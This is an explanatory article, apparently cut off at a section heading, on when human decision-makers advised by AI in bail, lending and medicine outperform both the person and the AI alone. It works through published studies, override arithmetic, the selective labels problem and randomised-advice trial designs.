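# Human-AI complementarity as the design goal for AI advice in criminal justice, finance and healthcare

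## What is advice-giving AI, and when does it complement the person it advises?

Advice-giving AI is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation, and the person then makes the final decision. Courts, lenders and hospitals use it for decisions that law or custom leaves to a professional. Some systems are simple enough to work out by hand, while others use thousands of variables. Human-AI complementarity means that a person with the advice decides better than either the person or the software alone. Pairing an accurate system with a competent professional does not guarantee this.

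Judges in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah can consult a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, when deciding on pretrial release. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* (APPR trains courts to use the tool), a public points formula uses nine factors covering a defendant's age, criminal history, present charge and past court appearances. It estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date, to be arrested again and to be arrested again for violence. Each jurisdiction draws up a separate matrix that turns these scores into suggested release conditions. The judge, who also knows the facts of the case and may hear from both sides, makes the decision.

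A small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province gives its staff more detailed advice. Its model, described in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or denial, a loan amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer reads the recommendation, spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague who handled the application, and then decides all four.

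A model can derive a diagnosis from the pixels of an X-ray and suggest it to the radiologist. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that the radiologist may also have spoken to the patient or read the medical record, which the model has not seen.

### Advice, automation and deferral

Software can also make such decisions with no person involved. Upstart, an American lending marketplace, reports that more than 90% of its loans go through without human intervention on its side. At the Zhejiang lender, loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and the model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. But a regulatory cap on interest rates had left the model less able to offset high risks with higher rates, and it rejected so many applications that it held back the company's growth. The company then hired new loan officers and gave them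 the final decision.

Deferral mixes the two. A rule lets the system decide some cases itself and passes the others to a person. A lender might let its model approve the clear applications and send the doubtful ones to an officer. With advice, the person decides every case, even when the advice is selective and the system shows its recommendation only when it is likely to improve the decision. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a selective system for pretrial predictions. In independent aggregation, the person and the AI make separate judgements, which are combined by a fixed rule such as an average, so neither advises the other.

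American medical law has its own test for what counts as advice. A 2016 statute excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the criteria. Among other things, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the recommendation.

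This test depends on the maker's intent, but the maker does not control how people use the advice. A doctor who accepts every suggestion without checking it has in effect automated the decision, even if the system is labeled as advice-giving. The Zhejiang officers are clearly not doing that, since the model had recommended denying 61% of the loans they approved.

### Three systems to compare

Judging AI advice requires results from three systems: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. Standalone accuracy is the AI's score on its own, and joint decision quality is the quality of the final decisions a person makes with its advice. The statistical study *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examines whether AI improves decisions compared with a human-alone or an AI-alone system.

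Research on courts often covers only part of this. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) sorts that research by three questions: how well a tool predicts, how its predictions compare with human ones, and how its recommendations affect judges' decisions. A tool could predict very well, and better than judges do, yet have no effect on their decisions because they ignore it.

"Better" also needs a stated measure. Chen and colleagues use loan profit, and many experiments use the share of correct answers. In courts even correctness is hard to establish, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date or commit a new offence, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision hides the outcome that the other decision would have had. The risk model that Noti and Chen used was built from 47,141 past cases in which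 the court had released the defendant, so its accuracy for the kind of person judges detain is uncertain.

Suppose a person gets 76% of decisions right, an AI gets 80% right, and the person with the AI's advice gets 77% right. The advice has helped, since 77 is more than 76. This is augmentation: the person does better with the advice than without it. But anyone who had simply used the AI's answers would have been right 80% of the time, so there is no complementarity. For that the pair would have to score above 80%. Hemmer and colleagues state the condition in terms of loss, meaning any measure of error where lower is better:

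L(pair) < min( L(person), L(AI) )

Papers use different terms for this condition. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human-AI synergy", and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses "complementary performance". Both papers collect results from earlier experiments, and a few of these, alongside the invented case, show how the comparison turns out.

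| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 76% | 80% | 77% | Augmentation only | n/a |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | Augmentation only | Bansal and colleagues |
| Nutrition prediction | 46% | 75% | 74% | Augmentation only | Bansal and colleagues |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only | Vaccaro and colleagues |
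| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Complementarity | Vaccaro and colleagues |

The hotel and bird figures come from one experiment, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for both tasks, but the participants were much better at the bird task.

The "AI alone" column in the income row shows that the AI would have done better unassisted. Without that column, the rise in the person's accuracy from 65% to 73% would look like a success. Researchers often leave it out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons from experiments with generative AI, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone. Across the whole set, people with AI did better on average than people without it, but in the 171, the pair did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

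Augmentation is still worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) note that it can be the more useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a judge has to make the decision, moving from 76% to 77% is a real gain, though the remaining gap to 80% reflects good advice that went unused.

### Following advice and overriding it

An override is a final decision that goes against the AI's recommendation. It can correct a mistake or introduce one. People can err by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting right advice (under-reliance).

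For yes-or-no decisions, a person advised by an AI does better than the AI alone only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 decisions, and the person rejects 8 of the 80 right recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Together they get 80 − 8 + 5 = 77 right, three fewer than the AI alone, because only 5 of the 13 overrides were right.

But very different behavior can produce the same total. A person who rejected 3 right recommendations and caught no wrong ones would also end up at 77, and so would a person who rejected 20 right ones and caught 17 wrong ones. Someone who almost never departs from the AI needs a different remedy from someone who often does, and we can't tell them apart by accuracy alone.

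Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, is one cause of over-reliance. People can also be too suspicious of a machine, and the same group can show both problems. Noti and Chen reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment on pretrial prediction, in which participants estimated a defendant's risk, saw the algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 36% of the predictions, the participant's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, participants made theirs worse after seeing the algorithm's estimate. Yet participants with the algorithm's help did far worse overall than the algorithm alone, although they could have matched it by copying every answer.

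### Why developers optimise standalone accuracy

Most developers nonetheless build and test the AI by itself. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that practitioners typically aim for the most accurate system, as if it would act autonomously, even when its job is to advise people in criminal justice, finance or healthcare. Riedl and Weidmann write in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* that AI benchmarks also typically evaluate models in isolation, so they don't measure how the models perform when people work with them.

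This is partly because standalone accuracy is easier to measure, requiring only a file of old cases with known outcomes. The researchers behind the Public Safety Assessment used about 750,000 cases to choose its factors and over 500,000 to check its predictions, without needing judges to take part. Finding out what judges do with the scores requires another kind of research, which APPR lists separately as implementation studies. These need courts that have already adopted the tool, and they take people's time, so they are impractical for a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model within a week.

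The other part is the assumption that "better algorithmic advice will lead to better human decisions." Noti and Chen identify this as the "implicit expectation" behind research on what advice to give, which has mostly compared the algorithm's predictions with human ones. Jann Spiess, who studies algorithm design at Stanford's business school, made a related complaint to McDowell (2025) in *Designing AI That Keeps Human Decision-Makers in Mind*. He said the debate is all about whether the AI is better than the human, when people should be asking about its complementary uses.

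The assumption that better advice leads to better decisions has some support. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from an AI that outperformed them than from one that did not. But the effect of better advice also depends on when the person chooses to follow it. If a new version of a diagnostic model corrects only mistakes that doctors were already catching, the model becomes more accurate on its own but the diagnoses don't change. If it also makes a few new mistakes in the sort of case where doctors had learned to trust it, the diagnoses may get worse.

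### From Meehl's formula to the team

Researchers compared experts with formulas long before machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed the studies then available that compared clinicians' informal judgement with simple statistical rules. He had about 20 studies, depending on how one counts borderline cases. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, even though many of the equations were far from the best available.

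Meehl also gave the classic example of when a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should disregard it. The formula is sound, but it has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to include. The meeting at the Zhejiang lender gives officers a chance to look for facts of this sort. Chen and colleagues found that the officers' written comments mentioned family members who would support the borrower, explanations for lawsuits and recommendations from existing clients. But people can mistake a hunch for such a fact, and each time they do, they override a correct recommendation.

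Meehl compared the two to see which predicted better, but others have studied what they could do together. Hemmer and colleagues connect this idea with J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 vision of "symbiosis" between people and computers, and with 1990s forecasting research by Sanders and Ritzman, who found that statistical forecasts could improve when combined with those of a person who knew the context.

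Two papers from 2020 made the performance of the human-AI team an explicit goal for AI advice. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues drew a comparison with tennis, where the best-ranked player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. They considered a person who accepts the AI's recommendation when the AI is confident and otherwise works the case out unaided. The AI's accuracy then matters only in the cases where it is confident enough for the person to accept its recommendation. A developer might therefore do well to give up some accuracy in the other cases, and the paper proposed training the AI to optimize the team's expected performance.

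The other paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined earlier studies in which people did better when an AI explained its recommendations. In each of the studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, the AI alone would have done better still. They suspected that this was partly due to the choice of task, because people can add little to an AI that is far more accurate than they are. So they selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant, and ran experiments with 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. In every condition that combined a person with the AI, with or without explanations, the pair did better than either alone. The participants were crowdworkers doing tasks that need little training, so the experiments were quite different from a bail hearing.

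## When can a person and an AI together beat both alone?

A person can improve on an AI only in cases where the AI would have been wrong. So the potential for complementarity depends on which cases each gets wrong, and their overall accuracies don't show that. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 invented cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, but both are wrong on only 5. Someone who could always pick whichever was right would get only those 5 wrong, 8 fewer than the AI.

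A person and an AI working together might still get even those 5 right. For example, a radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour while the AI finds no cancer, and by comparing their reasons the two might arrive at the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. Choosing between their original answers would not be enough, because neither was correct.

### Different information and different abilities

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between a person's errors and an AI's to two sources. One may have information that the other lacks, or both may have the same information but be good at different cases. The researchers ran an experiment on each source.

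In one experiment on the role of information, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI based its estimates on each house's street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half of the participants also saw a photograph, which the AI did not have.

| Average error in the house price | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
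| Without the photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| With the photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

On their own, people who had the photograph were still much less accurate than the AI, yet they improved on its estimates by about $15,000. Without the photograph, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

In an experiment on differences in ability, 144 people identified the objects in 15 distorted images, and the AI saw the same images. About half the people worked with an ordinary image classifier. The others worked with one that the researchers had also trained on people's answers, so that it would learn to get the images people find hard right. Each AI got 4 of the 15 images (27%) wrong, and people alone got about 30% wrong. People's error rate fell to 25% with the ordinary AI and to 15% with the one trained on people's answers.

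On the full set of test images, the complementary AI made errors on 34%, compared with 27% for the other AI, so a developer choosing by standalone accuracy would have rejected it. But the researchers picked the experiment's 15 images so that the two AIs would tie while making different mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can make good use of a complementary AI, but weak evidence about how often a developer could produce one.

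Some disagreements between a person and a model are harder to score. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) points out that the person's objective may differ from the model's. A banker, for example, may care about keeping a client as well as about the risk of default. The model may also predict a proxy for what matters. One hospital tool predicted the cost of a patient's care instead of the need for it, which led to worse decisions for Black patients. If a nurse correctly overrode that tool for a very sick patient with low bills, the override would still count as an error when scored against cost.

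### Why shared errors leave nothing to gain

Suppose a person and an AI each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right. The best result they can get together depends on how much their errors overlap. If they fail on the same 20 cases, they always give the same answer, so the person learns nothing new from the AI's advice. If their errors are independent, they both fail on about 4 cases, so a person who always chose correctly when the two disagreed would get about 96 right. If their errors never overlap, that person would get all 100 right.

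No real method of choosing between a person's answer and an AI's is perfect, so the gain from combining them can disappear even when their errors only partly overlap. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) analyse rules that combine the two judgements according to how confident the person and the AI each are. They prove that once the correlation between the errors reaches a threshold, no such rule can outperform both the person and the AI. Their result does not cover discussion that produces an answer neither had before.

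Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, start from overlapping information instead of overlapping errors. They define the value of a piece of information, v, as how much it could reduce expected loss if someone used it as well as possible. With H for what the person knows and A for what the AI reports, the AI's value to that person is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

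Even an excellent AI adds almost nothing to a doctor's judgment if it has read the same test results and little else. But an AI with different information can be more useful to a doctor than it is alone. Take an invented disease that affects 1 patient in 100. The doctor notices a symptom that is 20 times as common in people with the disease, and the AI finds an unrelated signal that is also 20 times as common in them. Either finding alone raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 17%, while both together raise it to about 80%. If doctors treat when the probability is above 50%, they would treat this patient only with both findings. This only works if the AI reports its 17%, because a simple "no" would give the doctor no reason to reconsider.

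However, people may treat overlapping evidence as independent and count it twice. In Amin and colleagues' model, which includes this mistake, the person gains even from a weak AI when overlap is low. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a stronger one brings complementarity. When it is high, advising the person is never the best arrangement. If people never learn to use the advice better, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone at any level of overlap.

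### Counting corrections

The overlap between a person's errors and an AI's limits how well the pair can do, but how close they get to that limit depends on what the person does when the two disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) offers a way to count these responses for yes-or-no decisions in which the person records a first judgement, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. Each of the three can be right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight patterns. The digits are written in that order, so 101 means that the person was right, saw wrong advice and rejected it.

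| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Everyone right throughout | 947 | 6,464 |
| 101 | Person correctly overrides the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 010 | Person mistakenly overrides the AI | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Person switches to the AI's right answer | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Person switches to the AI's wrong answer | 21 | 540 |
| 001 | Person and AI both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
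| 110 | Person and AI both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 000 | Everyone wrong throughout | 82 | 1,126 |

Campagner and colleagues then define two conditions:

- Human correction: Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the person sticks to their own answer against the AI, they are right more often than wrong.
- Algorithmic correction: Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the person gives up their own answer for the AI's, the AI is right more often than wrong.

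Their first theorem is that the pair achieves complementarity if and only if both conditions hold, assuming that the final decision follows the person's first judgement and the AI whenever the two agree. This assumption rules out 001 and 110, so the final decision differs from the AI's answer only in 101, which gains a correct decision, and 010, which loses one. It differs from the person's first judgement only in 011 and 100. Human correction therefore holds exactly when the pair beats the AI, and algorithmic correction holds exactly when the pair beats the unaided person. Human correction is the same test as before, that more than half of the overrides must be right.

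People do sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share. The general condition allows for this. Let D be the net damage from abandoning shared answers:

D = Pr(110) − Pr(001)

Complementarity then requires both of the following, and the two together are enough:

Pr(101) > Pr(010) + D

Pr(011) > Pr(100) + D

If people abandon a shared answer more often when it is wrong than when it is right, D is negative and makes complementarity easier.

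In the knee MRI study, radiologists classified lesions from scans. They made 202 correct overrides and 238 mistaken ones, so human correction fails. Algorithmic correction holds, by 46 to 21. As expected from the theorem, the final decisions were more accurate than the radiologists' first judgements (0.77 against 0.76) but less accurate than the AI's answers (0.80). The advice gave the radiologists some augmentation, but they would have gained more by copying the AI's answers.

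The colorectal data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips. Human correction holds by 954 to 251 and algorithmic correction by 827 to 540. The final accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for the endoscopists alone and 0.73 for the AI alone. The first theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the endoscopists abandoned an answer they shared with the AI 418 times. But they were right to do so 245 times and wrong 173 times, so the general condition is easily met.

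These theorems follow from the definitions and hold for any set of yes-or-no decisions with known answers. So they can't predict whether a new pair will succeed, but they show where an existing pair is losing accuracy. Applying them requires a recorded first judgement and a known right answer for every case, and because of the selective labels problem, some of the right answers in bail decisions are unknown.

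### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven datasets, and three showed complementarity.

| Study | AI | First judgement | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides, right : wrong (101 : 010) | Switches, right : wrong (011 : 100) | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 : 238 | 46 : 21 | No |
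| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 : 102 | 71 : 12 | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 : 649 | 376 : 75 | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 : 350 | 184 : 61 | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 : 345 | 174 : 141 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 : 9 | 38 : 5 | Yes |
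| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 : 251 | 827 : 540 | Yes |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven cases, and the four failures all came from human correction. The AI was more accurate than the doctors' first judgements in those four cases and less accurate in the three successes. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap, where a strong AI can hinder complementarity because people stop correcting it. They attribute this to over-reliance, and recommend slowing users down and keeping them actively involved.

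The pattern is real, but the reported counts don't fit that explanation. In the four studies where the pair failed, doctors who were right at first kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. Doctors who were wrong at first switched only 16% to 41% of the time when the AI was right. The radiologists in the MRI study followed the AI's wrong advice 21 times and rejected its correct advice 238 times. This is under-reliance, and making them more sceptical of the AI could well have lowered their accuracy further. The endoscopists in the colorectal study followed wrong advice far more often, in 540 of 1,494 cases, and their pair succeeded.

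This problem is partly arithmetic. If a doctor never changes their mind, every case that only the doctor gets right counts as a correct override, and every case that only the AI gets right counts as a mistaken one. Mistaken overrides therefore outnumber correct ones whenever the AI is more accurate than the doctor. The same doctor would fail human correction with a more accurate AI and pass it with one less accurate than they are, without behaving any differently. A later section covers the psychology of why people hold on to wrong first answers.

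With a better AI, the person has to choose more carefully when to override it, because the AI is right in more of their disagreements. The doctors in the colitis study also rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it, by 345 to 174, but this did less harm because they were better than the AI to begin with.

Seven datasets are too few to establish much about how common any of this is. Five used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a working system, and both studies with a real AI were successes. The X-ray study, which had the largest gain, used only 12 images. The reported study sizes also don't always match the counts. For example, 12 radiologists classifying 120 lesions each would make 1,440 decisions, but the MRI counts add up to 1,548.

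### What a combination rule can guarantee

So far the person has decided case by case what to do with the advice. Two mathematical results limit what a rule can reliably do in the person's place, whether it gives the AI's view a certain weight or follows whichever side is more confident.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types. For each type the person alone has an average loss h, the AI alone has an average loss a, and the person with advice ends up with a weighted average of the two:

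c = (1 − w)·a + w·h

Here w is the weight on the person, which is between 0 and 1 and can differ by type. The model assumes that the combined loss depends only on h and a, and that within each type it lies between the two, inclusive.

In one example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the AI by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and for each type the doctor gives a weight of 75% to the grade from whichever of them, doctor or AI, is better at grading that type.

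| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Weight on doctor | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small differences:** type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.53 |
| **Large differences:** type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

The doctor gives the same weight to the better judgment, whether their own or the AI's, in both halves of the table, but the pair beats the AI only in the second half. When the doctor and the AI are almost equally accurate on each type of case, favoring the better one gains too little to offset the weight the doctor still gives the worse one.

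If the AI is at least as good as the person on average, complementarity requires that

Σ p·w·(a − h) > 0

where p is the share of cases of each type and the sum runs over all the types. In words, the person must outperform the AI once each type counts in proportion to the weight the person gets there. Three impossibility results follow. If w is the same for every type, the sum is just w times the difference between the average losses, which can't be positive. If the AI is at least as good on every type, no term in the sum is positive. And if neither side's loss varies between types, there is nothing to choose between.

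All this concerns averages of losses. Averaging predictions can do better, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a house is worth $500,000 and the person estimates $450,000 while the AI estimates $560,000, their average of $505,000 is closer than either estimate. Donahue and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, so their result doesn't count against averaging numerical estimates. Errors in yes-or-no answers can't cancel in this way.

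The model also raises a fairness problem. In the second half of the table, the average error falls, but the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 grades with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the doctor and AI together. Under these assumptions, a pair that achieves complementarity can't improve on the unaided person for every type of case, because the AI would then have to be better than the person on every type. If the types line up with race or sex, average accuracy may improve while accuracy for one group gets worse.

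The other result comes from *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024). The paper assumes that the person and the AI each state a probability for every case, and that both are calibrated, meaning that of the cases to which one of them gives 70%, 70% turn out positive. A fixed rule then converts the two probabilities into a yes or a no. The paper calls a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate of the two in any situation, and proves that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same one. Averaging the probabilities and following the more confident of the two are therefore not reliable. The theorem covers rules that use a calibrated probability for each case, so it is stronger than Campagner and colleagues suggest when they describe it as covering rules that use only overall accuracy.

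Calibration isn't enough to tell a lender whether to follow an AI or a loan officer when they disagree. Suppose the AI gives 100 loan applicants a 90% chance of repaying, and 90 do. The officer gives 20 applicants a 40% chance, and 8 do. Both are calibrated. If 12 applicants are in both groups, the lender sees the same two probabilities for them however many repay. If these 12 include all ten of the AI group's defaulters, only 2 of them repay and the lender should follow the officer. If they include all eight of the officer group's repayers, 8 of the 12 repay and the lender should follow the AI.

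Complementarity is still possible under the theorem, but no fixed rule can guarantee even modest results without information about how the two sides' judgements relate. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of information that help. One is that the judgements are independent, which nobody can ensure for a person and an AI. The other is data on how each side does when the other disagrees. They also find that, even without this information, following one side is safe if it is completely certain and calibrated. One side could therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious mistakes, as in Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure could be far off in the cases where the other side disagrees.

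Data on disagreements takes time to collect, and a new model may replace the old one before there is enough of it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what someone can do who doesn't know how good the AI is. Their benchmark is the person alone, so in the terms used here they study augmentation, which is easier to achieve. In their main model the person estimates a quantity, errors follow a normal distribution and the loss is the squared error. Someone who knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth could profit from any new information in them. Someone who doesn't know can be sure of a gain only if

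γ < δ · (noise share of the person's estimates)

Here δ is the smallest covariance the person considers possible between the AI's predictions and the truth, and γ is the strongest link between the AI's errors and the person's own. The noise share is the fraction of the variation in the person's estimates that is unrelated to the truth.

If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is zero or less and any informative AI will help. As the correlation rises, the AI must be more accurate, or the person less accurate, for the AI to help, which Byun and Wilder describe as a movement towards automation. They then compared people's predictions with those of large language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks, and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the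 correlation but did not consistently remove it.

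## How can one tell whether advice improved a decision?

To find out whether a diagnostic AI has improved diagnoses at a hospital, someone has to compare decisions made with its advice to similar decisions made without it, and needs a way of telling good decisions from bad ones. The hospital can also count how often its doctors accept the AI's suggestions and ask them whether they trust it, but neither measures whether the diagnoses got better.

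### Why following advice is a poor measure

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate decision quality from trust and reliance, which researchers often confuse with it. Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is the behavior of following or overriding its recommendations. A doctor who is short of time may follow an AI that she doesn't trust, and following it may make her decisions better or worse.

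Suppose an AI is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases, and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. If the person follows the 7 right ones and overrides the 3 wrong ones, all 10 decisions are right. If the person follows the 3 wrong ones and overrides 3 of the right ones, only 4 decisions are right. Accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% with the same AI and the same reliance rate. A person who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones would average 58%.

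A person who cannot tell the AI's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones could still improve by following it more often, because it is usually right. If the AI is right 70% of the time when choosing between two options, going from following half of its recommendations to following 90% would raise the person's expected accuracy from 50% to 66%. A designer who had just added explanations to the screen might think the explanations had improved people's judgement, when people had only become more compliant and would still do worse than the AI alone.

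Equal gains in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behavior. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people follow only 30% of the AI's recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, they follow 90% and are wrong every time they override one.

Small experiments are also vulnerable to luck. In the ten-case example, a person who follows 7 recommendations chosen at random has an 18% chance of beating the AI.

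### The outcomes that nobody sees

All of this assumes that someone knows the right answers. In bail hearings they know only some of them, because they can see how a defendant behaves on release only if the defendant is released. This problem is called selective labels. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants whose files look the same, releases 80, and requires cash bail from the other 20, who made threats in the courtroom. Police later rearrest 8 of the 80, or 10%.

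The judge required bail from the 20 defendants because of threats that the files don't mention. If these defendants were as likely to be rearrested as the ones the judge released, 2 of them would have been rearrested and 18 of the bail decisions were unnecessary. If half of them would have been rearrested, only 10 were unnecessary. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which estimate is right, because the judge would go on requiring bail from people who make threats. Lenders have the same difficulty with the applicants they reject, who never get the chance to repay.

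### Randomising the advice

Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found a way around much of this problem, which they published in 2025 in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signature alone or require cash bail. The method has three parts:

1. **Randomise the advice.** The software produces a recommendation for every case, but the judge sees it only in a randomly chosen half. The judge still makes every decision, so the trial is possible even where the law requires a human decision.
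2. **Keep the arrested person blind to it.** If defendants don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, it can affect their later behavior only through the judge's decision.
3. **Define errors by what would happen on release.** A false negative is a release followed by a new arrest. A false positive is bail for someone who would not have been rearrested if released without it.

The researchers can count false negatives directly. They can't count false positives, but they can work out how much the number changed. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 people in each group:

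| | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and rearrested | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Released and not rearrested | 600 | 630 | +30 |
| Given bail | 250 | 230 | −20 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With advice, the judge released 30 more of those people, so 30 fewer of them got bail they didn't need. There were also 10 fewer false negatives. In total, the judge made 40 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, which lowered the error rate by 4 percentage points.

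The error rate itself remains unknown. If 700 people in each group would have stayed out of trouble, the judge's errors fell from 250 to 210. If 800 would have, they fell from 350 to 310, which is also a drop of 40. In a real trial, the difference would have a margin of error, but calculating the difference requires no assumption about the people who got bail.

Comparing the judge with the AI alone is harder, because the AI never decides a case in this trial. Suppose it disagreed with the unaided judge in 260 of the 1,000 cases. In 200 of them, the AI recommended bail and the judge released the person. Of those 200 people, 50 were rearrested and 150 were not, so the AI would have made 100 more errors than the judge. In the other 60 cases, the AI recommended release and the judge required bail, so nobody knows whether the person would have been rearrested if released without it. The AI could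 have made anywhere from 60 fewer errors than the judge to 60 more in these cases. Overall, it would have made between 40 and 160 more errors.

This range is wide, but it shows that the judge is better than this AI. If the AI had recommended release in more of the cases where the judge required bail, the range might have included zero, leaving it unclear which was better. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining information from both halves of the trial. Their method also works for any system that can process the old files, and they used it to assess Llama 3, a language model that had not advised the judge.

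In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool's recommendations more often when they were shown, but the error rate did not change significantly. A researcher who had measured only agreement would have concluded that the tool was improving decisions.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the definition of error. Because the definition is based only on what would happen if someone were released without paying bail, it counts bail as correct for anyone who would be rearrested in that case, even if they would also be rearrested after paying. Taking both outcomes into account requires stronger assumptions.

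### Which errors matter more

Adding up the two kinds of error treats them as equally bad. Many people would disagree, some because they worry more about crime and others because they worry more about jailing people who can't pay. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore use a loss ratio, ℓ, which is the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative:

loss = false negatives + ℓ × false positives

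Suppose another tool leads the judge to release more people, resulting in 20 more false negatives and 30 fewer false positives per 1,000 cases. If the two errors are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and the loss falls by 10, so the tool helps. If a missed rearrest is twice as bad as unnecessary bail, ℓ is 0.5 and the same decisions raise the loss by 20 − 15 = 5, so the tool does harm.

The Wisconsin data show such a reversal. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's unaided decisions with a policy of never requiring cash bail. For non-white defendants, the data favored the no-bail policy if a false positive was at least 1.87 times as bad as a false negative, and the judge if it was less than about a tenth as bad. Between those values, the data were inconclusive.

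A lender can estimate ℓ, the relative weight of the two kinds of error, from its accounts by comparing the profit it loses when it rejects a good borrower with the cost of a default. A court has no such accounts, so its choice of ℓ is a value judgement. Researchers who report only an error rate have in effect set ℓ to 1, so it is better to report the range of ℓ over which their conclusion holds.

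### When advice in one case affects the next

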